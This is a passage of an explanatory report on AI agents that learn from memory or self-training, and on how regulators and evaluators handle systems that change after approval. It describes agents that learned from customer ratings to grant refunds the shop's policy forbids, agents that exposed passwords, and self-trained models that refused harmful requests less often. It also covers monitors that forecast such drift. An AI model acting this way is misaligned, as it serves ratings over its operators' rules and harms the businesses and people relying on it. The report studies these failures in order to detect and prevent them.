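Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent that started with an empty memory. After each conversation, a simulated customer rated the agent, and the rating went into its memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave the agent ten test requests. Its safety stayed about the same until round 60, when it collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it came to associate refunds with high ratings.

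An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a shop's agent sees how often each kind of action has earned a rating of at least 90. After 50 conversations, its memory shows:

- refunds: 3 successes out of 4, or 75%
- explanations of the refund policy: 15 successes out of 20, or 75%

A customer then demands a refund for headphones that fell into a swimming pool. The policy excludes water damage, but the customer insists, the agent gives in, and the customer rates it 98. Refunds now have 4 successes out of 5, or 80%. If this makes the agent more willing to grant the next doubtful claim, and that customer is pleased too, the rate rises to 5 out of 6, or 83%. After ten such refunds, it is 13 out of 14, or 93%.

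Every rating is genuine, but it measures the customer's opinion, and the shop pays for the refund. The thumbs-up clicks that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic had a similar weakness. Here, though, one customer can start the change in behavior, and it affects only one agent.

The sudden collapse is a single result from a simulation with Qwen2.5-72B, and its details are hard to check. A simulated customer gives the ratings, but the instructions printed in the paper for that customer describe someone testing whether a salesperson will lie about a drone and don't mention refunds. A larger experiment supports the general finding. The researchers wrote 40 short histories in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with three successes and three failures, and gave them to seven models. No model acted unsafely without memory, but with it, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the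 misleading pattern in more than 60% of cases.

### Two copies and the same test

Suppose the shop has two copies of its agent, one for each branch. Before they start work, both refuse a refund for water-damaged headphones, so both pass that scenario. Only the first branch has the insistent customer. A few weeks later, its copy grants the refund and fails the scenario, while the other copy still passes. Both copies still have the same weights, software and instructions, and nobody has released an update.

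A test of an agent with its own memory applies to one copy at one time, unlike a test of a released update. If a company has 1,000 copies and each has a 1% chance per week of meeting a customer who sets off the refund habit, about 96 will have the habit after ten weeks. Testing only a fresh copy will never reveal it, and an engineer who tests 20 randomly chosen copies still has a 13% chance of missing it.

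Small experiments have produced this kind of divergence. In a simulated household task from *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026), an agent has to examine an alarm clock under a lamp. From the same starting point, one stored hint made it more likely to walk to the desk, and another made it look around instead. *Entropy in Conversational AI* (2026) found that initially identical agents diverged more when their histories differed than when they shared the same history, though it tested only ten pairs in an artificial setting. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes swapping memories between an agent with an authoritarian persona and ordinary agents. The altered agents' personality scores fell between those of the two originals.

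### Questions in a fixed order

Agent benchmarks generally assume that memory stays the same during testing, according to *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026). Some newer suites instead test whether an agent learns. In *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), each of six tasks is an ordered series of problems that share a hidden pattern. One task has 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it doesn't use. It should need fewer once it has worked out the naming scheme. Halfway through, the table names and column formats change, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong.

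Another task consists of 90 radio scans in three stages. New transmitters become detectable at each stage, and known ones sometimes stop transmitting. The correct answer is always the full set of channels, so the agent has to remember transmitters it can no longer detect. An agent that discards old information will do badly on this task, but one that never discards any will do badly after the database change.

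To separate learning from ability, the researchers run each agent twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh each time:

normalized gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without it) ÷ (highest possible reward − average reward without it)

If an agent earns 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4%, about the best result in the study, by keeping the whole history in its context. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost about twice as much to run. Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories, gained 20.2% with GPT-5.4, almost the same as GPT-5.4 gained with its plain history.

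The series contain only tens of problems, far fewer than an agent may handle in months of use. The researchers also did not test systems that change their weights. The suite has no safety measure, so if its reward were customer ratings, the agent that learned to grant every refund would show a gain.

### Lessons on Acme, tests on Beta

A user may also teach an agent directly by correcting it. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes 71 scenarios written for DC-Bench in which an agent is corrected while working on one company, Acme, and then gets a task about another, Beta. If a user asked for "USD" beside every amount in the Acme report, the agent should include it in the Beta report without a reminder. This tests whether the agent can apply a correction to a new task, which is harder than repeating it.

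The scenarios cover nine dimensions: changing behavior, applying a rule only under its conditions, handling exceptions, knowing how far to generalize, learning from failed tool calls, persistence, recall, keeping rules within their scope, and replacing old rules with newer ones. A model scores each answer against a list of requirements, and the results are averages over five runs. The agent complied 10% of the time without memory, 55% with simple retrieval of past conversations, and 95% with the researchers' own system, which turns corrections into short commands. The researchers also built the test suite, so an independent test would be useful.

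DC-Bench can also reveal regressions, but only in scenarios that the agent passes without memory. Without memory, it fully passed only seven of the 71, according to the per-scenario results. One of the seven checks that the agent does not apply a lesson where it doesn't belong, and three of the four earlier memory systems scored zero on it. The final system passed all seven, which is encouraging, but seven scenarios are too few to establish that a memory does no damage elsewhere.

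Each scenario also begins with an empty memory, so lessons from one scenario cannot interfere with another. None of the nine dimensions covers harmful corrections, such as a manager telling the agent to skip identity checks. A system that obeys corrections more reliably could do worse on a test that included them.

Two findings suggest that this risk is real. Vahdat and Vaezipoor found that agents followed commands better than descriptions of past corrections, and that adding a reason to a command did not help, because the model sometimes used the reason to overrule the command. Shao and colleagues instead told SE-Agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself, and its refusals of malicious requests rose from 87 to 107 out of 160. Writing lessons as commands, the format that does best on DC-Bench, may therefore make agents more likely to follow harmful ones, but neither study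 tested both effects.

### Stronger models and real histories

The objection that the misevolution experiments used small or old models is fair for the self-training results, most of which come from models with 7 or 14 billion weights. Some of those models were also weak at refusing harmful requests before any self-training. The smaller coder, for example, refused fewer than a third of the malicious requests at that stage.

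Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, as coding assistants that keep their memory in text files. They added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes and checked whether the assistants exposed passwords during routine tasks. The notes made exposure more common in all seven combinations of model and software. Opus had the smallest increase, so better models may reduce the problem. The software also mattered, since GPT-5.4 exposed passwords in 10% of tests on one platform and 30% on another. These estimates are rough because each condition had only 20 test tasks.

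A second objection is that the 40 short histories were written to be misleading, so the 60% failure rate does not predict how often real agents will go wrong. Memory also caused violations in the tests with real Enron emails, but at lower rates than in the simulated offices. None of these studies followed agents through months of work with real customers, so the rate in practice is unknown.

### Undoing what an agent has learned

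Another reply to these worries is that people can read and correct an agent's memory. A manager can delete a bad entry from the notes or restore last week's copy, whereas removing one lesson from a model's weights is much harder. Shao and colleagues recommend saving versions of an agent's state, marking the ones known to be safe, and testing changed components before use.

Deleting an entry works only if someone recognizes it as harmful and it has not influenced other entries. If the shop's manager deletes the refund for the wet headphones, the nine later refunds remain, and the success rate falls only from 93% to 92%. Summaries can also hide the source of a mistake. In an example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, an assistant combined two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a general range and then promised a third employee £20,000. Both original emails were accurate, so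 a search for false entries would not have found the cause.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair everything an agent has derived from a bad memory, or on whether the problem returns when learning resumes. One failure proves that a memory can do harm, but a repair has to work everywhere the agent might use that memory again.

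Further safety training can help when an agent's weights have changed. One Absolute-Zero model gave safe answers to 256 of the 400 HarmBench requests before it trained itself, 238 afterwards, and 251 after extra safety training. A company can also restore the old weights or an old memory, but this removes the useful lessons along with the harmful ones. In the shop, the restored agent would still receive high ratings for refunds, so it could learn the same habit again.

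## Approving a product together with its later changes

Most product approvals apply to one version, so the maker needs a new approval after a significant change. That is slow for software that improves every few weeks and hardly suits a system that learns from use. Some regulators therefore let a maker describe future changes in the first application, along with the tests each change will have to pass. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed rules for this, covering medical devices. The EU AI Act has a shorter provision for high-risk systems that keep learning. New United Nations rules for automated vehicles rely instead on monitoring after approval and on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough.

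### The three parts of a change control plan

The FDA calls its version a predetermined change control plan. Federal law allows such plans for every type of medical device but doesn't require them. The current guidance for devices with AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The agency reviews the plan together with the device. A plan lists only changes that would otherwise require a new application, so minor fixes don't belong in it.

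In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the previous edition, officials explain the three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and install each change. Every change on the list needs its own methods and measures.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

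After approval, the manufacturer checks each change against the plan. If the plan lists the change, and the change has followed the protocol's methods and met its performance limits, the manufacturer can install it and keep a record without another FDA review. Any other change, including a planned one that fails its test, falls under the ordinary rules, which usually require a new application.

### A program that outlines organs

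Before radiation therapy, someone has to outline the tumor and the healthy organs on a scan, which can take hours by hand. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reports that the FDA has cleared GE HealthCare's MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, which does this with AI, together with a change control plan. The new version adds models for the brain and pelvis. Yesil Science does not describe the plan's contents, so the plan below is invented:

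| Planned change | Test before release |
|---|---|
| Retrain the pelvis model on more scans | Average overlap with experts' outlines of at least 0.85 on 200 stored scans |
| Accept scans from a new type of scanner | The same limit on 200 scans from that scanner |
| Use a smaller, faster network | The same limit, with no organ more than 0.02 below the cleared version |

A common measure of overlap is:

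overlap = 2 × shared volume ÷ (volume in the program's outline + volume in the expert's outline)

If the program and the expert each outline 50 cubic centimeters as bladder, and 45 of those are in both outlines, the overlap is (2 × 45) ÷ (50 + 50) = 0.90. A version that also outlined the liver would fall outside this plan, however accurate it was, because the liver is not on the list.

The plan's tests can still miss a regression. Suppose 20 of the 200 patients have metal hip implants, which distort the scans. The cleared version scores 0.88 on the other 180 patients and 0.85 on these 20, for an average of 0.877. After retraining, the scores are 0.91 and 0.60. The average rises to 0.879, so the update passes even though the program has become much worse for patients with implants. The protocol would catch this only if it had a separate limit for these patients, which someone would have to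 think of before the first approval.

### Small losses and combined changes

A manufacturer that compares each version only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. The FDA's rules favor comparing each version with the cleared one. The impact assessment should show that the device will remain as safe and effective with any of the planned changes as without them. A similar rule applies to competitors that use the 510(k) route, by which many devices reach the US market. The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a plan, the FDA requires a comparison with the version it cleared, without any changes later made under the plan. Small losses in one company's product therefore cannot lower the standard for the next company's.

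The plan also applies only to the version of the device it came with. If the manufacturer makes a significant change that the plan doesn't include, it must submit the modified device for review and establish the plan again.

Combined changes are harder to test. With five planned changes, each either installed or not, there are 32 possible versions, and 31 of them differ from the cleared one. If each change retrains the network, the order can matter too, as it did for the driving planners in the ContinualDrive experiment, and five changes can be made in 120 orders. The impact assessment has to consider the changes' collective effect, but it is an argument about possible versions, most of which will never exist.

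### Devices that adapt by themselves

A plan can include changes that software makes automatically. The FDA asks manufacturers to state whether a change will happen automatically or with people involved, and whether it will be the same on every device or depend on the hospital or patient. Yesil Science writes that GE HealthCare can release future model updates automatically. That may only mean the company doesn't have to file a new application for each update, not that the software learns from a hospital's scans overnight.

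A program of the second kind would still have to follow its plan by testing each new version against the protocol and rejecting those that fail. Each hospital would need its own test scans. If a hospital had only 20 and the program made no serious errors on them, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such errors would still be about 14%. A manufacturer that tests one central update on 2,000 varied scans and also finds no serious errors could put the limit at about 0.15%, although that figure is an average over hospitals and may not hold for each of them.

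### Planned learning under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, requires an assessment before a company sells or uses a high-risk AI system. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

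Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain the technical measures that keep the system compliant. This is close to the FDA's idea, but the Act does not require a separate test protocol for each planned change.

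Suppose a lender's software adjusts itself every month and, according to its documentation, will wrongly reject at most 5% of reliable borrowers. If the rate reaches 7%, the software's performance has changed more than planned, so the lender can no longer rely on the exception. If the rate stays at 5% overall but climbs to 12% for people under 25, it is less clear whether the exception still applies, and the answer may depend on whether the provider set a limit for that group.

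The Act also addresses feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. If the software rejects everyone from one neighborhood, the lender never learns which of them would have repaid. The next month's training data contains no repaid loans from there, so nothing corrects the software. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible, and to take measures against any loops that remain. The lender could, for example, approve a small random sample of the applicants the software rejects and see how many repay. Rerunning the suite on past borrowers would not reveal the problem, because the suite has the same gap as the training data.

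Providers must also collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life. Its automatic logs must help people identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification, which matters when a system changes gradually and nobody announces a new version.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The provisions on continued learning will cover only high-risk systems, which would normally exclude a coding assistant or a shop's customer-service agent. General-purpose models have separate duties.

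### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved UN Regulation No. 185 and a global technical regulation, which have largely the same technical content. Both cover systems that do all the driving within their ODD, including those in level 3 cars. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, and these countries will recognize each other's approvals. The global technical regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each country in this group is expected to start adopting all or part of it, and to explain why if it finds that it cannot.

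The binding regulation is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the expected wait at about a month, but the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, opened a six-month period for objections. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

The rules have four main elements:

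- The safety management system is the manufacturer's set of procedures for managing safety from design through use. Authorities audit it.
- The safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- Tests combine simulation, closed tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer has to show that each of these methods gives credible results.
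- In-service monitoring requires the manufacturer to follow the vehicles' performance after approval and report significant safety events.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks. Two manufacturers can therefore offer quite different evidence, and the authority has to judge both.

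### How much of the domain is enough

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's provisions on scenario coverage. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it benefits commercially from a strict reading, but the quoted wording is clear. The safety case must explain how the manufacturer selected scenarios for "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and it must state the method, metrics and targets. The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations that call for prompt action, and failures such as a broken sensor.

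None of the quoted provisions sets a minimum coverage percentage. Foretellix calls reasonable coverage a pass/fail criterion, but the manufacturer chooses the metric and the target, and the authority decides whether they are reasonable. The TNO researchers' tag-based coverage might serve as the metric, but a short list of tags makes 100% easy to reach.

The regulation also allows manufacturers to measure coverage by the scenarios in the tests and by the skills the vehicle demonstrates in them. The results can differ. If engineers simulate a car cutting in sharply to test emergency braking, but the vehicle has already slowed down for another reason and never has to brake hard, the test covers the cut-in but not emergency braking. Petri's audits have a similar problem when a model overlooks the planted opportunity to misbehave.

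Assessors look at the combined coverage of simulation, track and road tests. Suppose a domain has 100 listed situations. Simulation covers 80, track tests cover 25 and road tests cover 40, but 20 of the track situations and 35 of the road situations are also simulated. If track and road tests have no situations in common, the combined coverage is 80 + 5 + 5 = 90 situations, or 90%. Twenty-five of these are tested only in simulation, so the evidence for them depends entirely on how realistic the simulator is. The rules therefore also require evidence that the simulator is credible.

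In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on judging combined coverage. The proposed measures are the operating environment, the vehicle's skills, the types of scenario and the rules of the road, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which summarizes the working papers. A footnote in the proposal notes that none of these can robustly document coverage on its own. Another proposal encourages manufacturers to justify how many scenarios they use to test fallback responses, such as pulling over, but drops earlier references to statistical methods for choosing sample sizes.

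### Updates, retraining and monitoring on the road

The UN rules are less developed on what happens after an update. Inside Global Tech notes that vehicles must support software updates, and a separate regulation, No. 156, covers how manufacturers manage them. But in spring 2026 the drafting group still listed "system updates and thresholds" as a topic for later work. Neither Inside Global Tech's overview nor Foretellix's list of coverage requirements mentions a vehicle that learns on the road.

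Older guidance is stricter in principle. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarizes a recommendation that AI software updates should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. Deciding which changes are significant still takes judgment. Waymo's engineers, for example, might not have expected the August 2025 release to affect stopping for school buses.

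In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a different approach, an "AI management system". According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), authorities would check how a manufacturer handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors vehicles, so they would not have to approve each model update again. Japan has asked governments and companies about end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task. GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the replies reports a common view that Regulation No. 185 generally applies to these systems. Respondents also discussed retraining.

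In-service monitoring could show authorities that an approved vehicle has changed for the worse, but that depends largely on what manufacturers have to report. According to one working paper, the rules base some reporting thresholds on the events that trigger a vehicle's crash recorder. A car that drives past a stopped school bus without touching anyone would not trigger the recorder, so reports based on those thresholds alone would not have revealed Waymo's problem.

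Near misses can give an earlier warning than crashes. The European Commission tested possible indicators on recordings of ordinary drivers that contain 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The gap to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Both measures are better suited to rear-end crashes than to failures to stop for children, and automated vehicles may crash in ways that human drivers seldom do.

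The FIA, an international federation of motoring organizations, welcomed the rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that "the true test of these systems will come from operational experience". Monitoring vehicles in operation supplements scenario coverage by finding situations missing from the list, but only after vehicles have met them in traffic.

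### Counting changes as well as scenarios

The three sets of rules treat later versions differently:

| | FDA plan | EU AI Act | UN driving rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker fixes in advance | Each change, its tests and its limits | Planned changes in the system and its performance | The safety case and the procedures for managing safety |
| What can trigger a new review | A significant change outside the plan, or one that fails its protocol | A substantial modification | Thresholds for updates still under discussion |
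| Scenario coverage | Depends on the tests for each change | No coverage measure for planned changes | Must be reasonable, by the maker's own metric and target |

A change control plan can extend coverage to future versions because it adds the planned changes to the denominator:

coverage of the plan = pairs of change and scenario that have a test ÷ (number of planned changes × number of scenarios)

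The FDA's rules do not include this formula. They require a test method for every change but leave open how many scenarios each method must use. Suppose a plan has five changes and the device has 100 relevant scenarios, which makes 500 pairs. If each method uses only the 20 scenarios that seem most relevant to its change, the five methods together cover 100 pairs, or 20%. They would miss any effect the manufacturer did not expect that appears in the other 400, such as the change in predictions that made Waymo's cars pass school buses. Rerunning all 100 scenarios after every change would raise coverage to 100%.

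That is realistic for a program that outlines a fixed list of organs. The manufacturer can store the scans, run the program on all of them overnight and compare the results with those of the cleared version. The formula still counts each change separately, so it does not cover all combinations of changes. But if the manufacturer tests each new version before release, it only has to test the combinations it actually uses.

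### A model whose changes nobody can list

A general-purpose language model has no fixed list of uses to test, unlike medical software that covers a set list of organs. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o shows why a plan that approves changes in advance might fail for such a model. OpenAI could have listed "add a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings" as a planned change and attached its usual tests. The update made the model sycophantic, but it would have met the plan's conditions because none of those tests measured sycophancy.

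If OpenAI had written the plan a year earlier, when people used ChatGPT less for personal advice, it would also have had less reason to test such conversations. The tests in a plan are fixed when it is approved, but the uses of a general-purpose model keep changing. Predicting which scenarios a change will affect is also hard. On this view, regulators who approved a plan for a general-purpose model would be approving a list of tests that is bound to be incomplete.

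The best reply is that a plan can list the ways a developer changes a model, without having to predict the model's behavior. The list is short: new training data, rewards, standing instructions, tools and kinds of memory. For each of these, the plan could require a run of the whole test suite, a comparison with the approved version, a limited trial and a way to restore the old model. Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer could produce about 1,750 versions a year. No agency could review them one by one, so reviewing the procedure may be the only possible kind of approval.

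An outside reviewer might also have noticed that OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no launch test for it. The plan could then have required such a test before any training on users' reactions. A plan could also require developers to update the test suite as people's use of the product changes, but the regulator would then be approving tests it has not seen.

The reply is a convincing argument for controlling releases, but it does not provide a total against which to measure coverage. A developer can run every scenario in the suite after each change, but nobody knows what share of a general-purpose model's uses those scenarios represent. A plan therefore works better for a deployment with a declared domain, such as a bank's payment agent, than for the underlying model. Even in such a deployment, an agent that learns through its memory may have no release at which to run the tests. The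 developer could keep new memories out of use until the agent passes, but the agent would then be slower to learn from a correction.

Approving procedures also requires people who can judge them. A proposal for a UN working group on AI in vehicles, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, warned that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. Yesil Science makes the related point that hospitals have to trust the manufacturer's own tests of medical updates.

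A British commission has suggested starting with limited permission instead of a list of future changes. *Regulating Medical AI Like Learner Drivers* (Yesil, 2026) explains that medical AI would first receive a provisional authorization, like a learner driver, and would have to be shown to work in real clinics under strict limits. Monitoring would continue for as long as the system was in use. This could reveal changes that nobody had listed, but Yesil doubts that busy hospital staff could watch for small declines in performance without dedicated funding.

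## Testing the paths a learning system can take

Even a flexible approval procedure needs a fixed version of the system to test, and an agent that learns from every conversation does not provide one. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators study behavioral trajectories, the paths that a system's capabilities and propensities take as it gains experience. In their May 2026 paper, they argue for a research program and report no experiments. Other researchers have tried parts of the idea.

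### A state and a profile

The proposal describes a learning system by its internal state z, which includes its weights, its memories and the conversation so far. In each turn the system receives an input x, produces an output y and gets feedback r. An update rule U combines these into the next state:

next z = U(z, x, y, r)

For the shop's customer-service agent, x might be a demand for a refund on wet headphones, y the refund, and r a rating of 98. The update writes all three into the agent's memory.

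The state is a poor basis for comparison, because it can contain billions of numbers and its format differs between systems. Psychologists face a similar problem with people. They cannot describe someone by listing every gene and experience, so they measure a few lasting traits. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise reduce the state to a behavioral profile b, a short list of capabilities and propensities that tests can estimate. With invented numbers, the shop agent's trajectory might look like this:

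| Part of the profile | At release | After 50 conversations | After 60 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: answers policy questions correctly | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| Propensity: refuses unjustified refunds | 98% | 97% | 40% |

A profile leaves out the particular facts a system has stored, its tools, and its permissions. Two copies with identical profiles can therefore pose different risks if only one has a customer's bank details in memory or can pay refunds without approval.

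### Mapping and forecasting

The proposal has two aims, mapping and forecasting. Mapping, which the researchers call landscape characterization, means finding out which profiles a system can reach and how likely each one is. Forecasting means predicting which profile a particular copy will reach. Before release, a map might show that 5% of the shop's agents pick up the refund habit within 100 conversations. After release, a forecast might show that the copy in one branch will probably pick it up within its next ten conversations.

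Pacchiardi and colleagues expect mapping to help most with ordinary use that goes wrong, and forecasting to help most against attackers. An attacker might gradually weaken a tutor's refusals with a series of individually harmless chemistry questions. A forecast could reveal the direction of this change before any single question looks suspicious.

Evaluators map these paths with a trajectory sandbox. They start many copies of the system and give each one a long series of sessions, during which it learns as it would in use. The experience can come from a script, simulated users who react to the system, or the system's own choices. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause learning, run a test suite, record the profile and let learning continue.

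For forecasting, developers train a model called a predictive monitor on the sandbox records. Each training example contains a state, the experiences that followed and the profile that evaluators then measured. The monitor should also output a certainty estimate with its forecast and raise an alarm when a copy's path becomes hard to predict.

### Sandboxes and monitors so far

Researchers have tried all three sources of experience, though in separate experiments:

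| Source of experience | Closest trial | Tests along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave office assistants about 4,000 messages in each simulated office | 40 fixed questions after every 200 messages, with memory set to read-only |
| Simulated users | Shao and colleagues had a simulated customer rate a service agent | Ten requests after every ten rounds |
| The system's own choices | Shao and colleagues had a coding model train on tasks it set itself | Safety tests after every ten training steps |

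These experiments showed that behavior can change along a path, but none estimated how often an agent goes wrong across the range of histories it might have, which a map requires.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) ranks the evidence such experiments can produce. A single test of the final memory is the weakest because it doesn't show when a benefit appeared or whether it disappeared and returned. A short experiment that tests one capability before learning, just afterwards and again after a later update gives stronger evidence than a long history with one final score. The strongest design adds a log of events and a matched run in which the agent's memory is reset. Asawa and colleagues already use matched runs, but to measure learning rather than safety.

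Existing monitors predict only a short way ahead. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers gave a small Llama model up to 128 example answers in the style of a persona, such as a narcissist. The model's own answers changed slowly at first and then suddenly. A formula that treats each example as evidence for the persona predicted the probability of these answers with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data, so a sudden change can be predictable. However, the held-out data differed in how strongly the researchers had adjusted the model's internal activity, so the result does not show that the formula works for unfamiliar kinds of experience.

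*SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks which data an agent has seen during a task, how powerful its tools are and whether its actions are reversible, then calculates the chance that the agent will end in a violation. The monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred, with a false-positive rate of 11.8%. If these rates apply to whole tasks and one task in 100 leads to a violation, then 10,000 tasks would produce about 95 correct alarms and 1,170 false ones. If violations were common, most alarms would be correct.

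Al-Tawaha and colleagues use a monitor that checks the memories an agent has retrieved before the agent writes its answer. It caught 97% of memory-induced violations in the simulated medical office and 98% in the simulated university office, but judging by its overall scores, roughly half its alarms were false. Pacchiardi and colleagues want to forecast an agent's whole profile weeks ahead, but this is still only a proposal.

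### Ten kinds of experience in twenty sessions

Suppose each session gives the shop's agent one of ten kinds of experience, such as an insistent customer or a change of policy. The number of possible histories after twenty sessions is:

10 × 10 × ... × 10 (twenty times) = 10²⁰

A sandbox running a million histories a second would take about three million years to get through them all, and each additional session would multiply that time by ten.

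The number is much smaller if order doesn't matter. A history is then only a count of how often each kind of experience occurred, and there are 10,015,005 possible counts. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found some support for ignoring order. When they shuffled the messages in an assistant's history, violations still generally increased as the history grew, so the accumulated content mattered more than its sequence. But one memory design, which organizes its notes as a tree, had a substantially lower violation rate after a full shuffle. Even ten million histories would take 1,000 machines about 14 months to test at an hour each, and a single kind of experience, such as "an insistent customer", covers many different conversations.

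Evaluators therefore have to sample. Running 300 histories covers only 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the possible ordered histories, so the share covered is a useless measure. A statistical limit is more informative. By the rule of three, if 300 independent histories produce no bad outcome, the chance of one in any given history is below about 1%. That limit applies only to histories drawn in the same way. If the simulated customers in the sandbox give up more easily than real ones, evaluators will underestimate how many agents learn to grant refunds.

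### How change weakens a test result

Testing the released version still provides some information about later versions. How much depends on three quantities:

- e is the highest failure rate of the tested system that the tests leave plausible.
- d is the total variation between the old and new mixes of situations. It is the largest difference between the old and new probability of any group of situations.
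- c is the share of the new situations in which the changed system acts differently from the tested one.

The tested system fails in some group of situations, and the probability of that group can rise by at most d. Its failure rate in the new mix is therefore at most e + d. The changed system can fail only where the tested one would also have failed, or where the two act differently. This adds at most c:

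failure rate after change ≤ e + d + c

Suppose the shop's agent passed 3,000 independent tests without a failure, so e is about 0.1%. Water damage claims then rise from 2% to 3% of requests, so d is 1%. If the agent has also learned to treat one request in 100 differently, c is 1%.

| Clean tests | e | d | c | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 0 | 1.1% |
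| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 2.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 2.01% |

A 1% change in either the situations or the behavior matters more than all the uncertainty left by the tests. Running ten times as many tests before release barely lowers the limit.

The failure rate reaches this limit only in the worst case, where the tested agent would have mishandled all the additional claims and every changed response is a new mistake. The rate could fall if some changed responses are corrections. If reviewers find that one changed response in 20 is wrong, c can be divided by 20, which lowers the limit in the third row from 2.1% to 1.15%. The limit also holds only if the shop's definition of a failure stays the same. For an agent whose responses vary at random, c is the average total variation distance between the old and new response probabilities.

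The shop can estimate c by giving the same live requests to the current agent and a frozen copy of the agent it tested. It would need 3,000 comparisons without a difference to conclude that c is below about 0.1%, which is as many runs as a new test of the same strength would take. The advantage is that software can compare two actions without anyone having to decide which is right.

Estimating d is harder. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) proves a similar bound for a model that stays the same while the situations and the correct answers change. The paper measures the shift in situations by twice the total variation, but notes that this generally can't be estimated accurately from finite samples. The measure also exaggerates the danger, because it counts every possible group of situations, including those unrelated to the model's errors.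 The paper suggests training a classifier to tell old situations from new ones. If a classifier could not tell the shop's test requests from last week's messages, the mix would not have shifted in any way that this kind of classifier can detect.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a less pessimistic method, which gives partial weight to old evidence. In its example, an automated vehicle has driven through the winter and will now drive in summer, when the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000. The method then finds the least favorable conclusion consistent with these beliefs.

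After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, but they replace only about 120 new summer scenarios, and further winter driving adds little. The researchers leave changes in the vehicle's software to future work. For an agent that has learned from its users, an assessor would need some reason to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one, but the new tests are supposed to establish that.

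### Small differences that grow

Forecasting works only if similar copies with similar experiences develop in similar ways. In a chaotic system they do not, because small differences grow exponentially:

difference after t sessions ≈ initial difference × exp(λt)

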